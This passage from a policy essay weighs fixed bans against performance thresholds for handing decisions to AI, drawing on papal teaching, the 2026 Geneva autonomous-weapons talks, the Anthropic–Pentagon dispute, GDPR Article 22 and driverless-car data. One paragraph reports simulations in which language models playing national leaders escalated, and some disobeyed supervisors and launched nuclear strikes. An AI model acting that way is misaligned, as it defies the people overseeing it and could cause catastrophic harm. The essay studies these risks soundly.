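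The wider society also takes in people who leave. In the numerical example, half the members left and the rest were happier. A country can't strengthen itself by losing members this way, because it needs its half-committed citizens to pay taxes and serve in its army, and success in a war depends more on total effort than on the average. People who disliked a national ban on delegating to AI would mostly stay and try to repeal it or get around it.

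So the survival of the Amish is poor evidence that a state could renounce military AI. It is better evidence about institutions that a state protects. A court system or medical profession that kept certain decisions for people would face higher costs and complaints about delay, and might lose some clients, but no rival would conquer it. Amish businesses are in a similar position, and they survive in competition with firms that use every available tool. Ian Wengerd's firm even takes state and federal contracts, but he says it could not survive without modern technology, so protection from conquest does not remove the commercial pressure.

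In an essay quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and technology, asks whether the rest of society could have "an Amish-inspired conversation" about what AI should do for people and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Such a conversation would be easy enough to start, but an Amish district can also end one with a decision, because its members promised at baptism to accept the result and will see each other at worship two weeks later. A hospital or a town council might manage something similar for its own staff, as long as whoever pays for it would accept a decision against using AI.

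## Decisions to kill: a papal prohibition and the failure to make it law

The Amish can turn down a technology without risking invasion because the American armed forces defend them. An army has no such protector. If it keeps a person in charge of every shot and its enemy doesn't, it may lose the war, just as the Jews who refused to fight on the Sabbath lost their lives. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV laid down a fixed prohibition on delegating decisions to kill to AI. Six months later, a conference of 128 states could not agree even to start negotiating a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets.

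### The rule in *Magnifica Humanitas*

*Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo's first encyclical (a papal letter setting out Catholic teaching), is about AI. Paragraph 198 forbids entrusting lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to machines, even those that supposedly judge right and wrong more consistently than people do. This is a fixed prohibition because passing a performance threshold would not exempt a machine from it. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes a shorter version: "the decision to use lethal force cannot be delegated".

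Part of this was already Church policy. Leo's predecessor, Francis, told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. That August, the Vatican's envoy in Geneva repeated Francis's call for a ban to a group of government experts (Watkins, 2024, in *Holy See*). In a peace message quoted by GMA Network, Leo accused political and military leaders of a growing tendency to "shirk responsibility" by leaving life and death to machines. When he presented the encyclical, he said that people in the AI industry had warned him about autonomous weapons that nobody could effectively govern (Mares, in *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be ‘disarmed’*).

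In paragraphs 102 to 106, Leo treats decisions about credit, jobs and public services more leniently and sets no comparable ban on delegating them. This makes sense for individual decisions, because someone wrongly refused a loan can appeal or borrow elsewhere, while a killing cannot be undone. But the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would come mostly through these milder decisions, so even a perfectly kept ban on machine killing would do little to prevent it. A bank could reverse any single loan decision, but it might be unable to reverse the handover as a whole once it had no loan officers left.

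On 30 October 2026 Leo returned to the subject in an address to AI researchers, at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The third of the five points in his address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), was that people must never delegate certain decisions. It cites paragraph 198 and the next two, which add criteria and requirements. In the English wording in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain "subject to effective, informed and responsible human oversight".

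The prohibition covers more than killing, because decisions about freedom include arrests, prison sentences and border checks. In the English version of the speech, Leo gives the example of a person placed on a "target list", while the Italian version refers to a list of suspects, which sounds more like police work than war.

But the October wording also requires less than paragraph 198, which forbids handing over the decision. Under the October wording, a commander could claim to keep a decision "subject to oversight" by sitting in front of a screen while the machine picks targets. Virginia's parole law has the same weakness. Leo presumably chose the words "effective" and "informed" to exclude nominal review, but someone would still have to specify how many seconds per target an informed overseer needs and what the overseer must be able to see. He seems aware of this. According to Associated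 Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), he told the meeting that the principles were already known and that the institutions to apply them were missing.

### Why a better machine would not change the answer

Leo has several reasons for the rule, and they depend on performance to different degrees.

One reason concerns what a machine is. In paragraph 99, which Leo quoted in October, he writes that AI systems have no experiences or body and do not know from within what love, friendship or responsibility means. On this view, only someone who can grasp what a death is may decide to cause one, even if a machine would make fewer errors. If a later system did have experiences, this reason would no longer hold, and the prohibition would need another. Leo would presumably reply that no machine could have them, but people who don't share his account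 of the human person may be less certain.

Another reason is that somebody must answer for a killing. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a weapon commits a war crime on its own judgment, it is unfair to blame the programmer, who did not intend it, or the commander, who could not foresee it, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that nobody can fight justly with such weapons. But a legislature could make commanders liable in advance for whatever their weapons do, as the law often makes employers liable for their staff. Commanders who knowingly accepted that risk would have little ground for complaint. I think law could narrow this gap in accountability, which makes the gap a weaker basis for a permanent ban than it first seems.

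*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports another argument Leo makes for the rule in the encyclical, that delegating force to machines undermines the basis for justifying any war. The essay also raises the concern that automated force will fall hardest on the people least able to build such weapons or resist them.

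Against this, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually behave more ethically than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and can hold their fire even if they are destroyed as a result. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth said they had mistreated civilians, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. If robots did eventually behave better, more civilians would die under Leo's rule than without it.

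That is a serious cost, and Leo's argument does not remove it. But the reliable obedience that makes Arkin's robot attractive also makes it dangerous in the wrong hands. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a test of how well a weapon tells fighters from civilians would not measure the loss of that check on governments. Arkin's gain may well be larger than this loss for an army that obeys the law, but a treaty also has to cover governments that might turn their armies on their own people, for which the loss is much larger.

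### How far "irreversible" reaches

The ban on irreversible decisions would cover a great deal if read literally. It would cover a surgical robot that chose where to cut, because a surgeon cannot put back an organ. It would also cover automatic emergency braking, which the European Union requires in new cars. The program decides in a fraction of a second whether to stop, and people can die if the car stops needlessly and is hit from behind, or if it fails to stop for a pedestrian.

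Leo almost certainly did not mean to forbid automatic emergency brakes. A narrower reading would apply the ban only when a machine decides to impose irreversible harm on someone who has not accepted the risk. This would allow the brake, because it is meant to prevent harm and no driver could react as quickly. It would also allow surgery if the patient has agreed to let the machine choose. It would still forbid a program from deciding which patient should lose a ventilator, even if the program saved more lives than a doctor would.

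A ban on machines deciding to kill is harder to apply to air defence. Warships have carried guns since the 1980s that can detect and shoot down missiles automatically, because a crew might have only seconds to respond. These guns protect people and aim at objects. But in 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, after mistaking the British jet for a missile. The Vatican's paper for the Geneva conference addresses such cases by asking for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons and a ban on those that target people or "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. How many accidents to expect depends on how well a weapon performs, so even this fixed prohibition depends partly on a performance threshold.

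### Geneva, November 2026

Popes have little power to enforce a ban on a weapon. In 1139 a church council under Innocent II forbade the use of crossbows and bows against Christians, but Christian rulers kept hiring crossbowmen. States would have to adopt a ban on autonomous weapons, and INFOVATICANA's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the Vatican asked for a binding treaty.

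The forum for negotiating a legal prohibition was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its best-known success is a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, which no army had come to depend on. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, urged states to start negotiating at the convention's Seventh Review Conference. They called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral red line" in a statement quoted in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026).

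The conference ran from 16 to 21 November. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

Russia's argument has some legal basis. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian deaths. An attack's legality depends mainly on those standards, so a machine that met them more reliably than soldiers do would have a good claim to be lawful. This test is close to a performance threshold. The states that wanted a treaty replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Much of the disagreement in Geneva was therefore about whether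 a fixed prohibition or a performance threshold should apply to killing.

The convention works by consensus, which in practice lets any state block a decision. Magnus Løvold describes the result in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Early in the week, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which meant states still disputed them. On Friday, someone proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the text referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone from the text.

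The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross committee regretted it. Løvold favours a treaty and is scathing about the outcome, but Jurist's account supports his main point, that Russia and the United States prevented a mandate to negotiate. Either country can also block the finished text, since it requires consensus.

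Løvold concludes that states which want rules will have to make them outside the convention, as they did with landmines. After talks under the same convention fell short of a ban, a group of governments wrote their own treaty in 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave the treaty. They were the first members to do so, and they had the most reason to expect an invasion by a country that had never accepted the ban.

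A majority treaty on autonomous weapons would run the same risk. In the ten-firm model, refraining was in a firm's interest as long as seven of the ten did so, but all the firms were equal. Ninety-eight states could not protect one another in this way if the states with the strongest armies stayed out. They might still make these weapons disreputable and reduce the number of companies willing to sell them.

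### American policy and Anthropic's contract

The American military has its own rule, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive permits such weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again, after realistic testing, before use. Some supervised systems that defend ships and bases are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when military need is urgent.

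In Kaplow's terms the directive is a standard, because officials decide what "appropriate" means case by case. It allows a person to exercise judgment by choosing an area and a time, and then to let the weapon select the targets. It also suits a military that expects its machines to improve, since better test results make approval easier without changing the wording.

In early 2026 the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, over who may set such limits. The department wanted its suppliers to permit all lawful uses, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said publicly that it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

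Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that today's AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. That is a performance threshold, though many people who argued about it publicly treated it as a moral line. The company and the pope opposed the same weapons in 2026, but they would disagree about a reliable autonomous weapon. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) mentions that an Anthropic co-founder, Christopher Olah, attended the presentation of the encyclical.

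After Anthropic refused, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. OpenAI, a rival, announced its own agreement with the department within about a day. The published terms bar OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, a narrower exclusion than Anthropic's. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuit was still going on when the encyclical appeared in May. The ten-firm model assumed that an authority would penalise firms for crossing the line, whereas here the authority was also the customer and penalised Anthropic for keeping its exclusion.

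The department had a reasonable point about authority, since voters did not choose Anthropic and a country that lets its suppliers decide how it may fight gives up some control to them. But that is an argument for the legislature to set the limit, and Parnell's statement left that decision to the department.

Amodei has also made his position depend on what other countries do. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he argued in a February CBS interview that democracies might one day have to defend themselves with such weapons if their enemies fielded them first. This condition resembles Mattathias's exception, which let the enemy decide when it began. Applying it also requires knowing what the enemy has deployed. Suppose two rivals each promise not to go first, and each has an independent 10% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has done so. The chance that both promises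 last a year is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Over ten years it falls to about 12%, even if neither side intends to break its promise.

### Human control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is striking because they are rivals who agree on little.

They gave up very little by stating it. Both countries have missile submarines that are meant to survive a first strike, so neither needs to fire within seconds. By contrast, a battlefield drone that waits for a person's approval is useless once the enemy jams its radio link. Unlike a firm in the ten-firm model, a state whose machine started a nuclear war by mistake would probably bear enormous losses itself, and it hardly needs the extra speed. The decision is also rare and belongs to a single leader, and leaders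 seldom want to give that power away.

In *The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman describes how Soviet planners, afraid that an American nuclear strike would kill their leaders, considered a system that would retaliate automatically. They settled on one called Perimeter, which left the final step to a few officers in a deep bunker.

Experiments with language models give leaders another reason to be careful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which five models played national leaders choosing among actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In a later study of twelve models, some disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched nuclear strikes. Those models are now old. If newer models behaved better, this reason would be weaker, but a mistake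 would do just as much harm.

Nobody can verify the promise, however. Fujimoto and Benz contrast it with a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show whether a person or a program makes a decision. An inspector would need access to a state's most secret command systems, and engineers could change the software the day after the visit. Fujimoto and Benz think that formal arms control for AI may be premature and recommend openness between militaries as a first step. The nuclear promise can probably do without inspection for now because each side has its own reasons to keep it, but a ban on autonomous drones cannot rely on such reasons.

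The promise also covers only the final decision to launch. Fujimoto and Benz describe American plans to use AI to gather and interpret information for commanders, and to connect nuclear command to the same network. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning would keep the formal authority to launch, but the decision would depend largely on whatever had produced the warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Petrov had no power to launch anything, but his job was to decide what to tell his superiors. The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima would let a program do that job, whereas the American nuclear policy review of 2022 would protect it by promising to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision.

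## Automated decisions about people: Europe's legal limit and its loosening

The European Union has restricted automated decisions about loans, jobs and benefits since 2018 under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. These decisions are milder than the ones Pope Leo reserved for people, but a bank that refuses a loan because of a computer's score may know little else about the applicant, much like a president acting on a computer's warning. Britain replaced its own copy of Article 22 in 2026, and the EU is considering a looser version.

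### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union split this into three conditions that must all hold: there must be a decision, automated processing alone must have produced it, and it must have such an effect.

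The article doesn't apply when a program ranks job applicants but a manager then reads their files and chooses. Under guidelines that the EU's privacy regulators adopted in 2018, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result, so a clerk who routinely applies the machine's output doesn't qualify.

Cancelling someone's benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly serious effects. Most advertisements and recommendations fall below that level, so a company can automate millions of small choices about what people read without Article 22 applying.

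Although the article describes a right, the court called it "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody complains. The prohibition is fixed, because no level of accuracy lifts it, but it has three wide exceptions. An automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, must meet stricter conditions.

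Loans, insurance and jobs all involve contracts, so the exception's reach depends largely on what counts as "necessary". Under the 2018 guidelines, automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work, which makes the exception hard to use for a bank that could employ loan officers. But the guidelines say that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need a program to sift them. If applicants use AI to send out more applications, more employers could qualify for the exception without any change in the law.

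Each parliament decides how narrow to make the exception for national law. Germany's general rule for public authorities is fairly strict. Since 2017 they may issue a fully automated decision only if a statute permits it and an official would have had no discretion. This rule is close to Moor's distinction between decisions under clear and fuzzy standards.

None of the exceptions depends on whether the machine decides better than people. Performance matters only in the safeguards that apply once an exception is met. For instance, a national law that authorises automated decisions must require sound statistical methods and steps to keep errors low.

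### How a credit score became a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

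Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she took the matter to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". So where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 forbids it unless an exception applies.

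Otherwise the article would have been easy to get around. SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Although the bank had the formal authority to lend, the court attributed the decision to SCHUFA, which had the real authority. By the same reasoning, Louisiana's risk score would count as a decision about parole, since prisoners who score too high never reach the board.

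The ruling closes this workaround only where someone can prove how lenders behave. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that it was less clear whether a score could be a decision, and that the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description to settle this. The judgment doesn't specify how often a low score must lead to refusal, so a lender that approved a few low scorers each month might escape it.

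The court did not ban credit scoring. As the law firm Michalsons notes, it sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provides an exception. The Wiesbaden judges had already doubted that it does, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their production. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the trade-secret defence in a case about an Austrian woman whom a phone company had turned down. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

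### Reviewers who change nothing

A firm can also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's office for technology in local government, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated". An organisation therefore gains a legal advantage by having a reviewer, but no further advantage from giving that reviewer time to think. The report insists that review must be "more than a token gesture", though this is hard to check.

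In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm because the promise of oversight makes a faulty tool look acceptable and moves the blame to a front-line employee. Green wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to get public approval and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, which is in effect a performance threshold for the reviewers.

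Evidence from real offices mostly supports him. A ProPublica investigation in 2023 found that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had signed off on 300,000 refusals in two months after a program flagged the claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. It found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 describe a British immigration tool whose users had to give written reasons for rejecting its recommendations, but not for accepting them. Experiments also find that people often follow bad advice from a machine.

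Low rates of disagreement are only weak evidence that human reviewers are careless. In the 2010s, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into groups that got different kinds of help, and clerks changed its result in fewer than one case in a hundred. The clerks may have been signing without reading, or the program may usually have been right. If a program is right 99.5% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrules it once in 200 cases and a careless one never does, so their records are nearly identical. A regulator could tell them apart by inserting cases with known errors, as airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto scans.

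Careful review also becomes harder to sustain as machines improve. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each of 200 cases a day and catches every mistake. If the machine errs in 10% of cases, the reviewer makes one correction every 20 minutes on average. If it errs in 0.5%, the reviewer makes one correction in the whole day's six hours and 40 minutes. A firm whose rivals spend a few seconds per case will be tempted to do the same, and Article 22 gives it no reason to admit the change.

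### Britain gives up most of the ban

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then replaced Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A company may now fully automate most significant decisions about people without meeting one of the old exceptions. The ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, which still require explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that makes the decision necessary.

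For other decisions, the company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

These safeguards don't set a performance threshold, because nobody has to show that the machine decides as well as the staff it replaces. They also keep very few people involved in the decisions. Suppose a lender gets 100,000 applications a year. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 20 loan officers. If a machine refuses 30,000 applicants and 2% of them ask for a human review, that leaves 600 cases. One person could review those in about six weeks, so the lender could obey the law with hardly any loan officers.

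The act does make one improvement by defining a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", a test that previously appeared only in guidance. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, set by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a future government could accept a very brief check. The intelligence services already have an easier test. Their decisions are exempt from the limit as long as the process includes an "opportunity" for a person to accept, reject or influence the result, even if nobody uses it.

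Nominal human review may do more harm under the new law than under the old one. A firm that claims meaningful human involvement doesn't have to provide any of the four safeguards, including telling people about the automated decision. People who never learn that a decision was automated have little reason to challenge the firm's claim.

The government argued for the bill mainly on economic grounds, predicting in 2024 that the whole package would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, supported the change to Article 22 because it would let organisations use automated decisions more widely. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, businesses had lobbied on the subject for some time, "often without appreciating it was not illegal" to automate decisions. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that the bill removed people's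 protection from significant automated decisions unless they involved sensitive data.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (19 November 2025) would amend several digital laws. Its version of Article 22 replaces the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. A new clause would make the contract exception apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

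EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Logically, "forbidden unless" and "allowed only where" permit the same decisions, but the rewording could matter in court. Judges usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

The clause on contracts would probably change more. Under the 2018 guidelines, a bank has to explain why it needs a machine when a loan officer could decide. Under the Commission's wording, the fact that a loan officer could decide would no longer count against the bank. Since a lender has to assess an applicant before lending, most automated credit decisions could then qualify as necessary. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

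The EU's member governments, which negotiate through the Council, first rejected both changes. Their first compromise text left the structure of Article 22 alone, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The second, in April, kept the prohibition. Several governments had asked for this, according to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But the second text restored part of what the Commission wanted by adopting its view of contracts in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide courts in reading a law.

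In this recital, the May version of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a firm may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the firm should choose the least intrusive, but it no longer has to compare them with a human decision. The governments kept the formal prohibition but widened its largest exception.

Competitiveness was one of the stated reasons for the package. The Commission wanted "to stimulate competitiveness", and the May text's first recital mentions "the competitiveness challenge of the Union". When the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, Ireland's minister Thomas Byrne promised that the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The reason given for changing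 Article 22 in particular was "greater legal certainty". Both motives may be sincere, since firms that know automation is lawful will do more of it. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, doubts the economic case, arguing that the cost savings rest on simplistic estimates and that looser rules could entrench foreign technology companies.

Another part of the Omnibus could make nominal review harder to discover. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber's drivers used the GDPR's right of access to their data to fight their employer. The Commission's text would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse that right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company might argue that a driver who requests data to contest a dismissal is abusing the right in this way. The Council's May text is more protective because it would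 require the company to demonstrate an abusive intention.

The old Article 22 was still in force at the start of December 2026. In June, two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, by the count in *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian campaign group noyb. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament still had no position in late October. Negotiations with the Council can't begin until it has one.

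### A flatter ban in Illinois

Illinois, by contrast, imposed new limits in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. Neither a client's consent nor a contract lifts these prohibitions, so the act lacks the two exceptions that most weaken Article 22.

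Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes if they take full responsibility for its output. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first agree in writing. AI may also draft treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them, but an investigator can't easily tell whether a therapist read a plan before signing it. The ban on AI talking to clients is easier to enforce because an investigator can see whether a chatbot is doing so.

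The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. The last exemption has proved important. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, a mental health app, had blocked users in Illinois, while another company, Earkick, had stopped using medical terms for its chatbot. Many people confide in general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which aren't marketed as therapists and largely fall outside the act, so the ban restricts companies that sell therapy more than it restricts people who want advice from a chatbot.

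The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It announced no fines in the act's first months, and the early effects came from companies changing their products.

The head of the regulator defended the act mainly on quality, contrasting qualified professionals with programs that assemble answers from the internet. That argument depends on how well the programs work. In a Dartmouth College trial published in March 2025, people with depression who used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist, but the comparison is still relevant because many people who need therapy are waiting for it.

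## Medicine and driving: handing over once the machine does better

If chatbots clearly treated depression better than therapists did, Illinois's ban would leave patients with worse care, and a performance threshold would be kinder. The same argument applies to any job where mistakes injure or kill people. This argument set off a public quarrel among the heads of leading AI companies in November 2026.

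### The dispute over ceding decisions

In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it is unclear how many employees hold this view. Its supporters argue from the example of self-driving cars that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or not at all. Likewise, they argue, once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

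Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposes letting AI govern people but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wrote that automating more of these tasks would often save lives, but that some automation may need to slow down or stop to protect jobs. Castro (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he compared rule by AI to autocracy, arguing that both may be efficient but that this does not justify giving up self-determination. Amodei thus defends a fixed prohibition on government by AI and something close to a performance threshold for tasks.

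The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief did not address his earlier remarks. In a New York Times interview that February, he had favoured handing "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. These remarks fit his distinction if "life-critical" means braking a car or reading a scan, but less well if it includes deciding which patients get a ventilator or which town to evacuate first, because those decisions are also acts of government. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans, which would be governing by almost any definition.

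His rivals had already objected publicly. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that it would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to lose "all agency and control and voice in the future" to cure cancer. Neither objection rebuts the argument from cars, because nobody loses their voice in society when a car brakes by itself.

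The three men seem to agree about government. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei using the same words about handing governance to AI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with him. All these companies sell systems that complete increasingly long tasks.

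It remains unsettled who decides when a task amounts to governing. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the AI companies' project of replacing people with machines. A program could make a parole decision from beginning to end, but that decision is also an exercise of state power over a prisoner. Driving is a much easier case for a performance threshold, because a driver has little authority over anyone else and a crash is fairly easy to recognise.

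### Driverless cars against human drivers

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. It examined Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The taxis covered about 50 million miles with no human driver and had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas covered 222 billion miles and had 4.06 reported crashes per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

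The two kinds of crash were hard to compare because companies had to report almost any contact, including scrapes, while American drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, and kept only 22%. This method is subjective, but they counted the doubtful cases as crashes, which made Waymo look worse.

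The advantage varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which partly explains why fewer people got hurt.

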